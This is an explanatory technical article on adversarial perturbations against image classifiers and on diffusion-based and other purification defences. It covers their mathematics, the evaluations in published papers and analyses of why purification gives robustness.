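# Cleaning inputs before a model sees them: diffusion purification and semantic masking against adversarial perturbations

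## What are adversarial perturbations, and how can an input be cleaned of them?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a machine-learning model's input, often too small for a person to notice, that an attacker chooses to make the model give a wrong output. Most research uses image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture, compute a score for each label on a fixed list ("cat", "ship", "truck") and output the label with the highest score. Researchers described the weakness in neural networks in 2013, and models that process language and sound also have it. Defenders can retrain the model to withstand perturbations, or they can leave it unchanged and add a purifier, a component that transforms each input before the model receives it.

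### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an explanation of adversarial perturbations that needs only a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose it outputs "cat" when the total is positive and "dog" when it is negative. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, each between 0 and 1. Suppose also that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the total for one picture of a cat is +0.60.

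An attacker may now change each value by at most 8/255, or about 0.031, which is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values in an ordinary 8-bit image. The attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each change reduces the total by only about 0.0003, but 3,072 of them reduce it by 0.96. The total drops to −0.36 and the output becomes "dog". In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where ε is the largest change per value, m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of values. With the same ε and m, the attacker can therefore shift the total further in a larger picture.

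Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the changes would mostly cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.02. Adversarial changes do damage because they are aligned with the weights.

A neural network has no single weight per input value, so the attacker uses the gradient, which gives, for each input value, how fast the network's loss (its measure of error on the correct label) rises as that value rises. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL). Later attacks mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps of the same kind and brings the image back within the permitted range after each one. On a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, even the one-step method raised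 the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, with a large ε of 0.25 on images that are nearly pure black and white.

Researchers dispute how far the linear picture explains deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges it with measurements in which an image and its perturbed version did not lie in the same linear region of the network, and the network was more non-linear along the attack direction than along random ones. The sum above is exact for a linear classifier but gives only an intuition for other classifiers.

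### Budgets, patches and attackers

A norm budget, also written ε, limits the size of a perturbation. The ℓ∞ size is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker alter every value in the image by up to 8/255 of its range. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, √(Σδᵢ²), so an ℓ2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can spread across the image or concentrate in a few pixels. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 (ℓ∞) or 0.5 (ℓ2) on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow quite different perturbations. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives a perturbation of length 1.74, over three times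 the ℓ2 budget, while an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 could move one value by half its range, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget.

Some attacks have no limit on how much they change pixel values. An adversarial patch is a visible perturbation confined to one region of the image. Its area is limited, but its pixels may take any value. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene before the camera records it, for example by putting a printed sticker on a road sign. Such a perturbation has to work from several distances and angles, and in changing light.

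Claims about a defence also depend on what the attacker knows. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) use "white-box" for an attacker who has the classifier's architecture and weights and the whole defence, except the random numbers it will draw at test time. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the purifier, so builds the perturbation against the classifier alone. A black-box attacker sees neither and works from queries or from perturbations built on another model. Perturbations built on another model often succeed because one perturbed image tends to fool many classifiers. Athalye and colleagues complained that researchers use these labels loosely, and preferred to list exactly what the attacker has.

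In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the full defence and designs the attack after the defender has settled every detail. Testing a purifier only against grey-box attacks does not show whether it can withstand an attacker who is trying to get past it.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the retrained model

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model labels correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the same share on attacked inputs, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the attack and the perturbation budget. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for one training method on one small architecture: 46.95% at a budget of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255.

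RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures most of its entries with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at 8/255. The top entry uses adversarial training, the defence that researchers usually compare purifiers with, and reaches 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

Adversarial training changes the model. For each training image the defender first searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on that perturbed image:

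min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the network, x an image and y its correct label. The inner search is expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times the cost of an ordinary one, and they trained the leaderboard's top entry on 300 million synthetic images. Their extrapolations level off near 90% robust accuracy however much computing power goes in. In a small test, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images, because about a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels. A budget of 8/255 on such small pictures is therefore not always invisible, and a score of 100% is not a sensible target for any defence.

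The method also lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs. Papers tend to leave this loss out because they report the defended model's accuracy without that of an undefended one. Bunzel (2026) made the comparison in *VanillaBench*. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 category were on average 12.01 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, and 7.59 points less accurate than an ordinary classifier of the same or a closely related architecture. The second figure is fairer because it mostly removes the difference between old and new architectures. A model trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations also gains limited resistance to perturbations of other shapes.

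Pre-processing defends a classifier without changing it. The defender replaces the classifier f(x) with f(g(x)), where the purifier g returns an image close to the one it received, ideally without the perturbation. Some purifiers use generative models, which learn what realistic data look like. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain that the defender can train such a purifier without reference to the classifier or to any attack, and so can protect a model already in use without retraining it or assuming what form the perturbation takes.

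### Purifiers before diffusion models

The simplest purifiers are ordinary image operations. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people barely see, which removes some of the perturbation. Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. In 2018 Guo and colleagues tested both on ImageNet, along with cropping and rescaling and two more elaborate methods. One drops random pixels and restores them by smoothing, and the other, called quilting, rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean pictures. The best method tested kept accuracy above 60% under the strongest attack they tried.

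Rounding the cat picture's pixel values may do little to remove the perturbation. With eight levels, neighbouring levels are 1/7, or about 0.143, apart. If pixel values are spread evenly, a push of 0.031 leaves nearly four in five at the same level. The rest jump a whole level, so the average push is still 0.031, and a linear classifier adding up the jumps would reach nearly the same wrong total.

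Other designers used generative models, on the theory that perturbed images are improbable and that a purifier should make them more probable. PixelDefend used a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel, and searched near the input for the image with the highest probability under that network. Defense-GAN used a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into an image, and replaced the input with the closest image the generator could produce.

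Energy-based purification uses a network that assigns each image a single number, its energy, which is low for realistic images. The purifier uses a procedure called Langevin dynamics, which changes the image in many small steps towards lower energy and adds a little random noise at each step. Score-based purification works similarly, but its network directly estimates the direction in which images become more probable. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that earlier purifiers usually performed worse than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks.

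### Hidden gradients

Rounding turns a smooth scale into steps, so the gradient is zero on each step and undefined at the edges. An attacker who relies on that gradient stalls, and the defence looks strong even though a perturbation that fools the system still exists. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and described three causes. Gradients are shattered when an operation such as rounding makes them zero, wrong or undefined. They are stochastic when the defence is random, because the gradient for one random draw is a poor guide to the next. They vanish or explode when the defence runs a network many times, because the calculation has to pass back through every repetition.

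Two of their countermeasures recur throughout the literature on purification. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defence in the forward direction and, when computing the gradient, substitutes a simpler function that behaves similarly. A purifier's output resembles its input, so the substitute can be the identity function, which changes nothing. In practice the attacker purifies the image, takes the classifier's gradient at the purified image, and applies it to the unpurified one:

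∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. It still works because, as the rounding example shows, changing the input changes the rounded output by the same amount on average.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking defences that use randomness. The attacker runs the defence many times on the same image, computes a gradient for each run and follows the average. The resulting perturbation works against a typical random draw, so the attacker does not need to guess which draw the defence will use.

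Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Accuracy under attack fell to 0% for the strongest of Guo's image operations. It fell from 32.8% to 0.0% for a defence that randomly resized and padded the image, although its designers had dismissed an attack over many random draws as computationally impossible. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 was 9%, down from a reported 46%. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 47%, and putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not improve on that.

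Attacks on Defense-GAN only partly succeeded, but they revealed a problem unrelated to gradients. Athalye and colleagues found that its generator could produce misclassified images that were close to correctly classified originals. A perfect version of the defence would have returned these images unchanged. The real Defense-GAN searched imperfectly for the closest image its generator could produce, which made that attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of handwritten digits. These purifiers rely on perturbed images being improbable, which is not always true, so a better generative model does not automatically make a safer purifier.

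In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more published defences, even though the designers had attempted adaptive attacks of their own. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack tailored to the defence.

BPDA only approximates the gradient, and the approximation can be poor for long random purifiers. Du and colleagues examined an energy-based purifier that takes 1,500 Langevin steps. With BPDA and EOT, they measured a robust accuracy of 49.80% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, not far below the 54.90% reported in the defence's original paper. They then computed the exact gradient through all the steps, storing the intermediate images and recalculating the rest to save memory, and robust accuracy fell to 6.08%. A purifier's robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit when it was measured with approximate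 gradients.

### Two families

The purifiers that researchers now study most take one of two approaches. Diffusion purification, which Nie and colleagues introduced as DiffPure, adds random noise to the whole input and then removes it with a trained diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn noise into realistic data. It treats every pixel alike and works without locating the perturbation, which suits small changes spread over the entire image. The other approach finds the suspect region, masks it and fills it with content predicted from the surroundings, a step called inpainting. This suits patches, whose pixels can be as bright or dark as the attacker likes, but it depends on placing the mask correctly.

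## How does diffusion purification clean an image, step by step?

Diffusion purification uses diffusion models, which researchers originally developed to generate new pictures. Generation starts from pure noise, while purification uses the same network but starts from a moderately noisy version of a real input. The goal is to recover that input without the perturbation.

### Adding noise and learning to remove it

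*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model as a pair of processes. A fixed forward process gradually turns data into noise, and a learned reverse process turns noise into data through the same intermediate stages.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used a forward process of 1,000 steps on pixel values rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each step shrinks every value slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve, with a separate draw for each value:

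xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · z,

where z is noise with a standard deviation of 1 and βᵢ sets the amount of noise. Ho and colleagues raised β evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. The shrinking stops the values from growing as noise accumulates, and after 1,000 steps almost nothing of the picture is left.

Adding up many small Gaussian draws gives another Gaussian, so a single calculation can replace any number of these steps:

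x(t) = √α(t) · x(0) + √(1 − α(t)) · ε.

Here t runs from 0 (the original image) to 1 (almost pure noise), and ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. As t increases, α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0. At time t, the original image has a weight of √α(t) and the noise has a standard deviation of √(1 − α(t)).

The forward process has no exact inverse, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020) made the steps infinitely small and applied a 1982 mathematical result that gives a random process running backward through the same distributions. Apart from the noise schedule, that process depends only on the score, ∇ₓ log pₜ(x), where pₜ(x) is the probability density of noisy images at time t. The score has one number for each value in the image, and together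 these numbers give the direction in which a small change to the noisy image increases its probability density fastest.

Nobody can write down the probability density of photographs, but a network can learn the score without it. The trainer takes a clean image, picks a random time t, adds noise ε by the formula above, and adjusts the network's parameters θ so that its output comes closer to the noise that went in. The quantity to minimise is the average of

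‖ε − ε_θ(x(t), t)‖².

If a noisy image could only have come from one clean image, its score is exactly −ε/√(1 − α(t)), so estimating the noise is the same as estimating the score, up to a scaling factor. When several clean images are possible, the network that minimises squared error outputs the average noise over them, weighted by how likely each one is. Dividing this average by −√(1 − α(t)) gives the score of pₜ. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) also presents the added noise as a way to make learning more stable, because the network fits a smoothed version of the data distribution.

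With a trained score network s_θ in place, the reverse process is

dx = −½ β(t) [x + 2 s_θ(x, t)] dt + √β(t) dw,

where time runs backwards, so dt is negative, and dw stands for fresh random noise. Each small step enlarges the image slightly to undo the earlier shrinking, moves it in the direction of the score, and adds a little new noise, which later steps remove. To generate a picture, one starts at t = 1 with pure noise and runs the equation down to t = 0.

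### The DiffPure algorithm

DiffPure covers only the last part of that path, and it treats every input the same way, attacked or not. For an input x_adv and a noise level t* that the defender fixes in advance, the procedure is as follows.

1. Draw Gaussian noise ε and compute x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_adv + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε.
2. Starting from x(t*), solve the reverse equation from time t* back to time 0. The result, x̂(0), is the purified image.
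3. Pass x̂(0) to the unchanged classifier and return its label.

No formula gives the exact solution in the second step, so Nie and colleagues approximated it with time steps of 0.001. A noise level of 0.1 therefore takes 100 denoising steps, each of which runs the network once. The researchers used existing public diffusion models, one from Song and colleagues' published code for CIFAR-10 and another for ImageNet. The forward and reverse stages both use random numbers, so purifying the same input twice gives slightly different images.

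Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, proposed a similar purifier with an extra term that keeps the result close to the input. They wrote the attacked image as x + δ, the clean image plus the perturbation, which splits the noisy image into three parts:

x(t*) = √α · x + √α · δ + √(1 − α) · ε.

The defender wants enough noise in the third part to hide the perturbation in the second, but little enough to preserve most of the image in the first. Wang and colleagues argued that the denoising should remove the perturbation too, because with enough noise x(t*) contains very little information about δ, and because a network trained only on normal images tends to move noisy images towards normal ones.

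### How much noise is that?

Song and colleagues' model uses a β(t) that rises in a straight line from 0.1 to 20, which are Ho and colleagues' values multiplied by the 1,000 steps. In continuous time, α(t) is e raised to minus the accumulated β:

α(t) = exp(−(0.1t + 9.95t²)).

For t* = 0.1, the exponent is −0.1095 and α is 0.896. The forward stage multiplies the image by √0.896, or 0.947, and adds noise with a standard deviation of √0.104, or 0.322. A perturbation budget of 8/255 on pixel values between 0 and 1 becomes 16/255, or 0.063, on the scale from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide. The forward stage shrinks this to 0.059, so the standard deviation of the noise is more than five times the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel value.

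| Noise level t* | Weight of the image | Standard deviation of the noise | Largest remaining perturbation | Noise ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.947 | 0.322 | 0.059 | 5.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.887 | 0.461 | 0.056 | 8.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.630 | 0.777 | 0.040 | 19.7 |

At t* = 0.3, the noise is about twenty times as large as the perturbation, but it also obscures much of the picture because its standard deviation is larger than the image's remaining weight. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a noise variance of 0.606 after 300 of the 1,000 steps, close to the 0.604 from the formula.

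The noise is less effective than a comparison of single pixel values suggests. In the earlier example of a linear classifier, the perturbation moved the total for a cat from +0.60 to −0.36. If that classifier received the noisy image directly, with the contrast restored, the noise at t* = 0.1 would mostly cancel in the sum. It would typically move the total by only 0.09, so the output would still be "dog". At t* = 0.3, it would typically move the total by 0.34, about a third of the perturbation's 0.96. Noise of this size hides the perturbation at each pixel but doesn't undo its combined effect, so any real cleaning has to happen during denoising.

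Nie and colleagues checked their gradient calculations on a case simple enough to solve exactly, and the same case shows what denoising does. Suppose that the "image" is a single number, and that clean values follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. With a perfect score, the purified value is on average a weighted mean of the input and the typical clean value:

average x̂(0) = w · x_adv + (1 − w) · μ, with w = αs² / (αs² + 1 − α).

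If clean values hardly vary, with s = 0.1, then w is 0.08 at t* = 0.1, and purification removes 92% of any shift the attacker makes. If clean values vary widely, with s = 1, then w is 0.90 and most of the shift remains. Raising t* to 0.3 lowers the two weights to 0.007 and 0.40. The extra noise removes more of the attack in both cases, but in the second it also pulls clean values much closer to their average, which shrinks the real differences between them. Real images have thousands of values that depend on one another, so these percentages do not apply to them.

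### Two theorems and the choice of noise level

Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems. One compares the distribution of clean images after noising, pₜ, with the distribution of attacked images after noising, qₜ. It measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = ∫ p log(p/q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. They proved that, for the noise process above,

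dD(pₜ‖qₜ)/dt = −½ β(t) · F(pₜ, qₜ) ≤ 0,

where F is the average squared difference between the two scores and cannot be negative. The divergence therefore never increases as noise accumulates, and it keeps falling until the distributions coincide. Nie and colleagues concluded that a large enough t* brings the two within any chosen small distance of each other.

The proof assumes that the distributions are smooth and fade out quickly at extreme values, but it uses no property of adversarial perturbations. The theorem therefore also applies to photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, which become harder to tell apart as noise is added. It does not guarantee that the difference between clean and attacked images fades before the difference between cats and dogs does. The theorem also describes whole populations of images, so even if purified images had the same distribution as clean ones,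 purification could still turn an attacked photograph of a cat into a convincing photograph of a dog.

Nor does the theorem give the speed of the decline. For one image and its attacked copy, a short calculation supplies it, because the two noisy versions are Gaussians with different centres and the same spread. Their divergence is

α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)).

For a CIFAR-10 image with every value changed by the full 8/255, this comes to 52 at t* = 0.1 and 4.0 at t* = 0.3. At t* = 0.1, a person who had both the clean and the perturbed image could tell almost without error which one a noisy image came from. At t* = 0.3, the same person would be wrong about 8% of the time. So the noise levels that DiffPure uses leave plenty of information about such a perturbation in the noisy image, although recovering it may require knowing exactly what to look for.

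The other theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. With probability at least 1 − η,

‖x̂(0) − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γ · C_s,

where γ is half the accumulated β up to t*. The constant C depends on the number of pixel values and on η, and the theorem assumes that the score never has a length above C_s/2. Both γ and the square root grow with t*, so more noise leaves more room for the purified image to drift. Nie and colleagues drew the practical conclusion that t* should be small enough to preserve the content that determines the label.

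The bound is a very weak guarantee. For a CIFAR-10 image and 95% confidence, C is about 81, so the middle term alone is 28 at t* = 0.1. On the same scale, the longest perturbation within the 8/255 budget has a length of only 3.5. At t* = 0.3 the term reaches 100, close to the distance of 111 between an all-black image and an all-white one. The bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and the bound equals the length of the perturbation, so it cannot show that purification ever brings an attacked image closer to the original. The bound is weak because one step in the proof adds the size of the score's correction to the size of the noise, although in practice the correction cancels most of the noise.

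Together, the theorems show that a higher noise level brings attacked and clean images closer together but allows more of the original content to change. They don't determine the best level. Nie and colleagues expected a favourable range in between, and in their experiments robust accuracy rose and then fell as t* increased. For ℓ∞ attacks, they used t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet. Lee and Kim point out that a defender has no proper way to validate such a choice in general, because the diffusion model trains without adversarial examples. A defender can tune t* against known attacks, but the resulting value may not suit a new attack.

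### The original evaluation

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and gave the attack access to the purifier as well as the classifier. Such an attack needs the gradient of the loss through every denoising step. Storing all the intermediate results takes more memory as the number of steps grows, so they used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation from the purified image back to the noisy one. This keeps memory use constant, but the gradient's accuracy depends on the solver's numerical error. In the one-number example above, the error shrank steadily as they reduced the step size.

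They averaged gradients over 20 random purifications and ran two versions of AutoAttack, the standard one and one intended for randomised defences. They reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set, but robust accuracy on a fixed random sample of 512 test images, because the attacks took too much compute to run on every image.

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a WideResNet-28-10 classifier, DiffPure reached 70.64% robust accuracy and 89.02% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model of the same design, among those trained without extra data, reached 65.24% robust accuracy and 87.50% clean accuracy. Both robust accuracies come from the same 512 images, which were slightly easier for the adversarially trained model than the full test set, where its robust accuracy is 63.44%.

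On ImageNet, at 4/255, DiffPure reached 40.93% robust and 67.79% clean accuracy with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. The most robust adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the comparison reached 37.89% robust accuracy. This lead of about three points is less certain than the one on CIFAR-10, because DiffPure's result had an error margin of 1.96 points. The lead was larger with DeiT-S, a classifier that uses a quite different architecture called a transformer. DiffPure reached 43.18% robust accuracy there, compared with 35.50% for adversarial training. Purification needed no new training recipe for the transformer, whereas the recipes for adversarial training did not transfer directly.

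Grey-box attacks, which target the classifier without access to the purifier, hardly affected DiffPure. In Nie and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, these attacks reduced the undefended classifier to 0% accuracy, but accuracy with DiffPure was 89.58%, about the same as on clean images. It fell 19 points, to 70.64%, when the attacker also had access to the purifier. Later tests with stronger attacks gave lower estimates, and Lee and Kim measured only 46.84% on CIFAR-10 at the same perturbation budget.

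## Why does adding and removing noise restore the right answer?

Classifiers usually label images correctly after DiffPure has purified them, but accuracy figures do not show what happened to the perturbation. Nie and colleagues described purification as recovering the clean image, and their theorem suggests that adding noise works by making attacked images statistically similar to clean ones. Liu and Wei (2025) tested both explanations in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* and found that neither accounts for the results. They attribute the robustness partly to purification shrinking the differences between similar images, and partly to the attacker not knowing the purifier's random numbers.

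### Does the image move back towards the original?

Purification can move an attacked image farther from the clean original, which would not happen if denoising removed the perturbation along with the noise. Liu and Wei attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with PGD at 8/255 and purified them with Ho and colleagues' diffusion model at a noise level of 0.1. The attacked images lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the originals. Adding noise raised the distance to about 9. Denoising removed most of that noise and brought the distance down to 3.64, which was still more than three times that of the attacked images. At that distance, a typical pixel value was off by about 17/255, about twice the largest change the attacker could make.

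Most of this displacement does not come from the attack. When Liu and Wei replaced the perturbation with random noise within the same budget, the distance rose from 1.00 to 3.60, almost exactly as before. Purification reduced the distance only when the initial disturbance was large, for example from 16.1 to 9.3 for random noise. On ImageNet, at 4/255, the distance rose from 3.5 to 17.7.

Euclidean distance can exaggerate visible differences, because shifting a picture by one pixel changes many values while the picture looks the same. Liu and Wei therefore also used the structural similarity index measure (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images:

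SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the mean of the pixel values in a window, σ² is their variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that keep the denominator from getting close to zero. The final score is the average over all windows, and it equals 1 for identical images. The attacked images scored 0.965 against the originals, and the purified ones scored 0.796.

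An image can move further from the original and still regain its correct label because the direction of a change affects the classifier more than its length does. In the earlier linear example, an aligned perturbation of length 1.74 moved the classifier's total by 0.96, while a change of length 3.64 in a random direction would typically move it by only 0.04. The purifier's errors tend to affect fine detail, so they are not purely random, but nobody chose them to mislead the classifier.

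### Do purified images resemble clean ones as a group?

Purification might work without recovering each original image, if its outputs look like ordinary clean ones. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a way to purify with stronger noise, still uses this explanation, citing Nie and colleagues' theorem as the reason that noise eliminates perturbations.

Liu and Wei tested it with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how closely one set of images resembles another. A pretrained network called Inception converts each image into a list of features. FID summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features, and compares the two summaries:

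FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower values mean more similar sets, and FID is zero when the means and covariances match.

Purification did lower the FID between attacked and clean images, as the explanation predicts. But a lower FID did not reliably go with higher robustness. Liu and Wei also tried a "reverse-only" purifier, which skips the forward noise and starts denoising the input straight away. As they increased the number of denoising steps from 20 to 150, its FID worsened from 0.150 to 0.201, while its robust accuracy rose from 3.5% to 43.0%. (They used a smaller set of features than usual, so these FID values are not comparable with published ones for image generators.)

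They found a similar mismatch with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, whose features reflect what a picture shows. With the standard purifier, 10 steps of noise and denoising moved attacked images closer to their originals in CLIP's features. At 100 and 150 steps, purification moved them further away, even though robustness was much higher.

FID differs from the divergence in Nie and colleagues' theorem, so these results don't contradict the theorem. They are evidence against the further claim that similar distributions produce correct labels.

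### Compression

The purifier's random numbers make its behaviour hard to see, so Liu and Wei separated the effect of those numbers from the effect of the input. They made copies of a clean image with small random changes, at an average distance of 1.00 from the original, and purified the copies in two ways.

When every copy received the same random noise, the outputs lay at an average distance of 0.24 from their centre. When the noise varied, that distance rose to 3.28, and it was almost as large when the input stayed the same. The random noise caused about 170 times as much variance in the output as the differences between inputs did.

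Each random draw of noise moves the whole neighbourhood to a new place and shrinks it to about a quarter of its width. The attacked image ends up close to where the clean image would have gone with the same draw, not back at the original clean image. Purification therefore reduces the difference between the two images, and the classifier usually still labels the purified clean image correctly.

Liu and Wei defined the compression rate to measure this shrinking. For a purifier f with fixed random numbers, a clean image x and a small change η, it is

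‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖ / ‖η‖,

averaged over random choices of η. A rate of 1 means no shrinking. They compared the standard purifier (DDPM), the reverse-only one and DDIM, which adds the same forward noise but uses no new random numbers during denoising. The table lists some of their results in order of compression rate, with robust accuracy against an attacker who knows the random draws.

| Purifier | Steps | Compression rate | FID | Robust accuracy |
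|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-only | 150 | 0.177 | 0.201 | 43.0% |
| Reverse-only | 100 | 0.195 | 0.184 | 34.9% |
| DDPM | 150 | 0.201 | 0.139 | 35.3% |
| DDPM | 100 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 23.7% |
| DDIM | 150 | 0.241 | 0.148 | 15.6% |
| Reverse-only | 50 | 0.248 | 0.161 | 18.5% |
| DDIM | 100 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 10.9% |
| DDPM | 50 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 8.6% |
| Reverse-only | 20 | 0.355 | 0.150 | 3.5% |

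Robust accuracy falls almost steadily as the compression rate rises, regardless of purifier, while FID follows no such order. The reverse-only results also count against the view that forward noise washes the perturbation out, because at 100 steps the reverse-only purifier withstood the attack better than DDPM, even though it added no forward noise. By the earlier calculation, the forward stage at t* = 0.1 shrinks differences between images only to 0.947 of their size, so nearly all the compression happens during denoising.

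At a compression rate of 0.231, a perturbation of 8/255 affects the classifier roughly as much as one of 1.8/255 would without a purifier, which explains the relationship. Liu and Wei searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the undefended classifier on each image, then counted the images for which it exceeded the reduced budget. This predicted robust accuracy of 26.0% for DDPM (measured at 23.7%), 40.9% for reverse-only (34.9%) and 10.6% for DDIM at 100 steps (10.9%). The first two predictions are too high, perhaps because the compression rate is an average over random changes, and an attacker can look for changes that shrink less. Liu and Wei also made predictions for ImageNet but left others to test them.

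Denoising compresses a neighbourhood because the scores of nearby images tend to converge. If images followed a multidimensional bell curve, a small denoising step of size h would multiply a displacement along direction i by

1 − h/σᵢ²,

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of images in that direction. As in the earlier example with a single number, displacements shrink fastest where images vary least. Photographs appear to vary freely in only a few directions. One estimate that Liu and Wei cite puts the number at about 45 for ImageNet, whose pictures contain many thousands of pixel values. Most directions therefore lead away from realistic images, and denoising compresses changes along them. It largely preserves changes that resemble natural variation between images, including any that an attacker has made.

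Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, studied this process pixel by pixel. They purified an image, added random noise of plus or minus 16/255 to every value, purified it again and recorded how the output changed. They did this with five noise patterns, averaging ten purifications each time. They classed a location as purified if its output never changed by more than 2/255. If the output always moved in the same direction, even though the noise went both ways, they classed the location as smooth. They classed the rest as sensitive, meaning an attacker could still use them.

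Their example maps show many smooth locations and fewer purified ones. They concluded that purification mostly smooths or redirects perturbations and rarely reverses them, which fits Liu and Wei's distance measurements. The maps are weaker evidence than those measurements, though, because they were interpreted by eye and made with random noise instead of attacks. For diffusion purifiers, leftover randomness may also explain some of the smooth locations. All five comparisons share one baseline, an average of only ten random runs, so an error in it would shift them all in the same direction.

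### The attacker's ignorance of the random draws

Randomness helps remove the perturbation as well as varying the output. *Purify++* (2023) describes an extreme case in which neither the forward nor the reverse process uses random numbers, so the reverse process exactly undoes the forward one and restores the perturbation along with the image. Adding random noise only in the forward process was enough to improve robustness.

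Liu and Wei tested how much robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the purifier's random draws by running PGD against DDPM on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 71.9% when the purifier made new draws at test time and 23.7% when it used the draws the attacker had planned for. They call the 23.7% genuine robustness and attribute the other 48.2 points to randomness. When the attack averaged gradients over 15 draws with EOT, accuracy with new draws fell only to 59.3%. On ImageNet, an attack using BPDA left 63.7% accuracy with new draws and 29.5% with known ones.

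EOT falls short because it finds a perturbation that works reasonably well on average over random draws of noise, while the defence uses one particular draw. Liu and Wei found an average correlation of 0.17 between the direction of the EOT perturbation and that of the best perturbation they could find for the actual draw. In their geometric model, an attack succeeds when its component along the best direction passes a threshold. A correlation of 0.17 puts only about a sixth of the perturbation's length along that direction, so most attacks fail. Real attacks did somewhat better than the model predicts, and the model is untested for correlations between 0.2 and 1 because no attack they tried fell in that range.

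Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, independently reached a similar conclusion by revealing the random numbers to the attacker in stages. They attacked a DDPM purifier on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and used EOT with ten draws when the attacker did not know the numbers.

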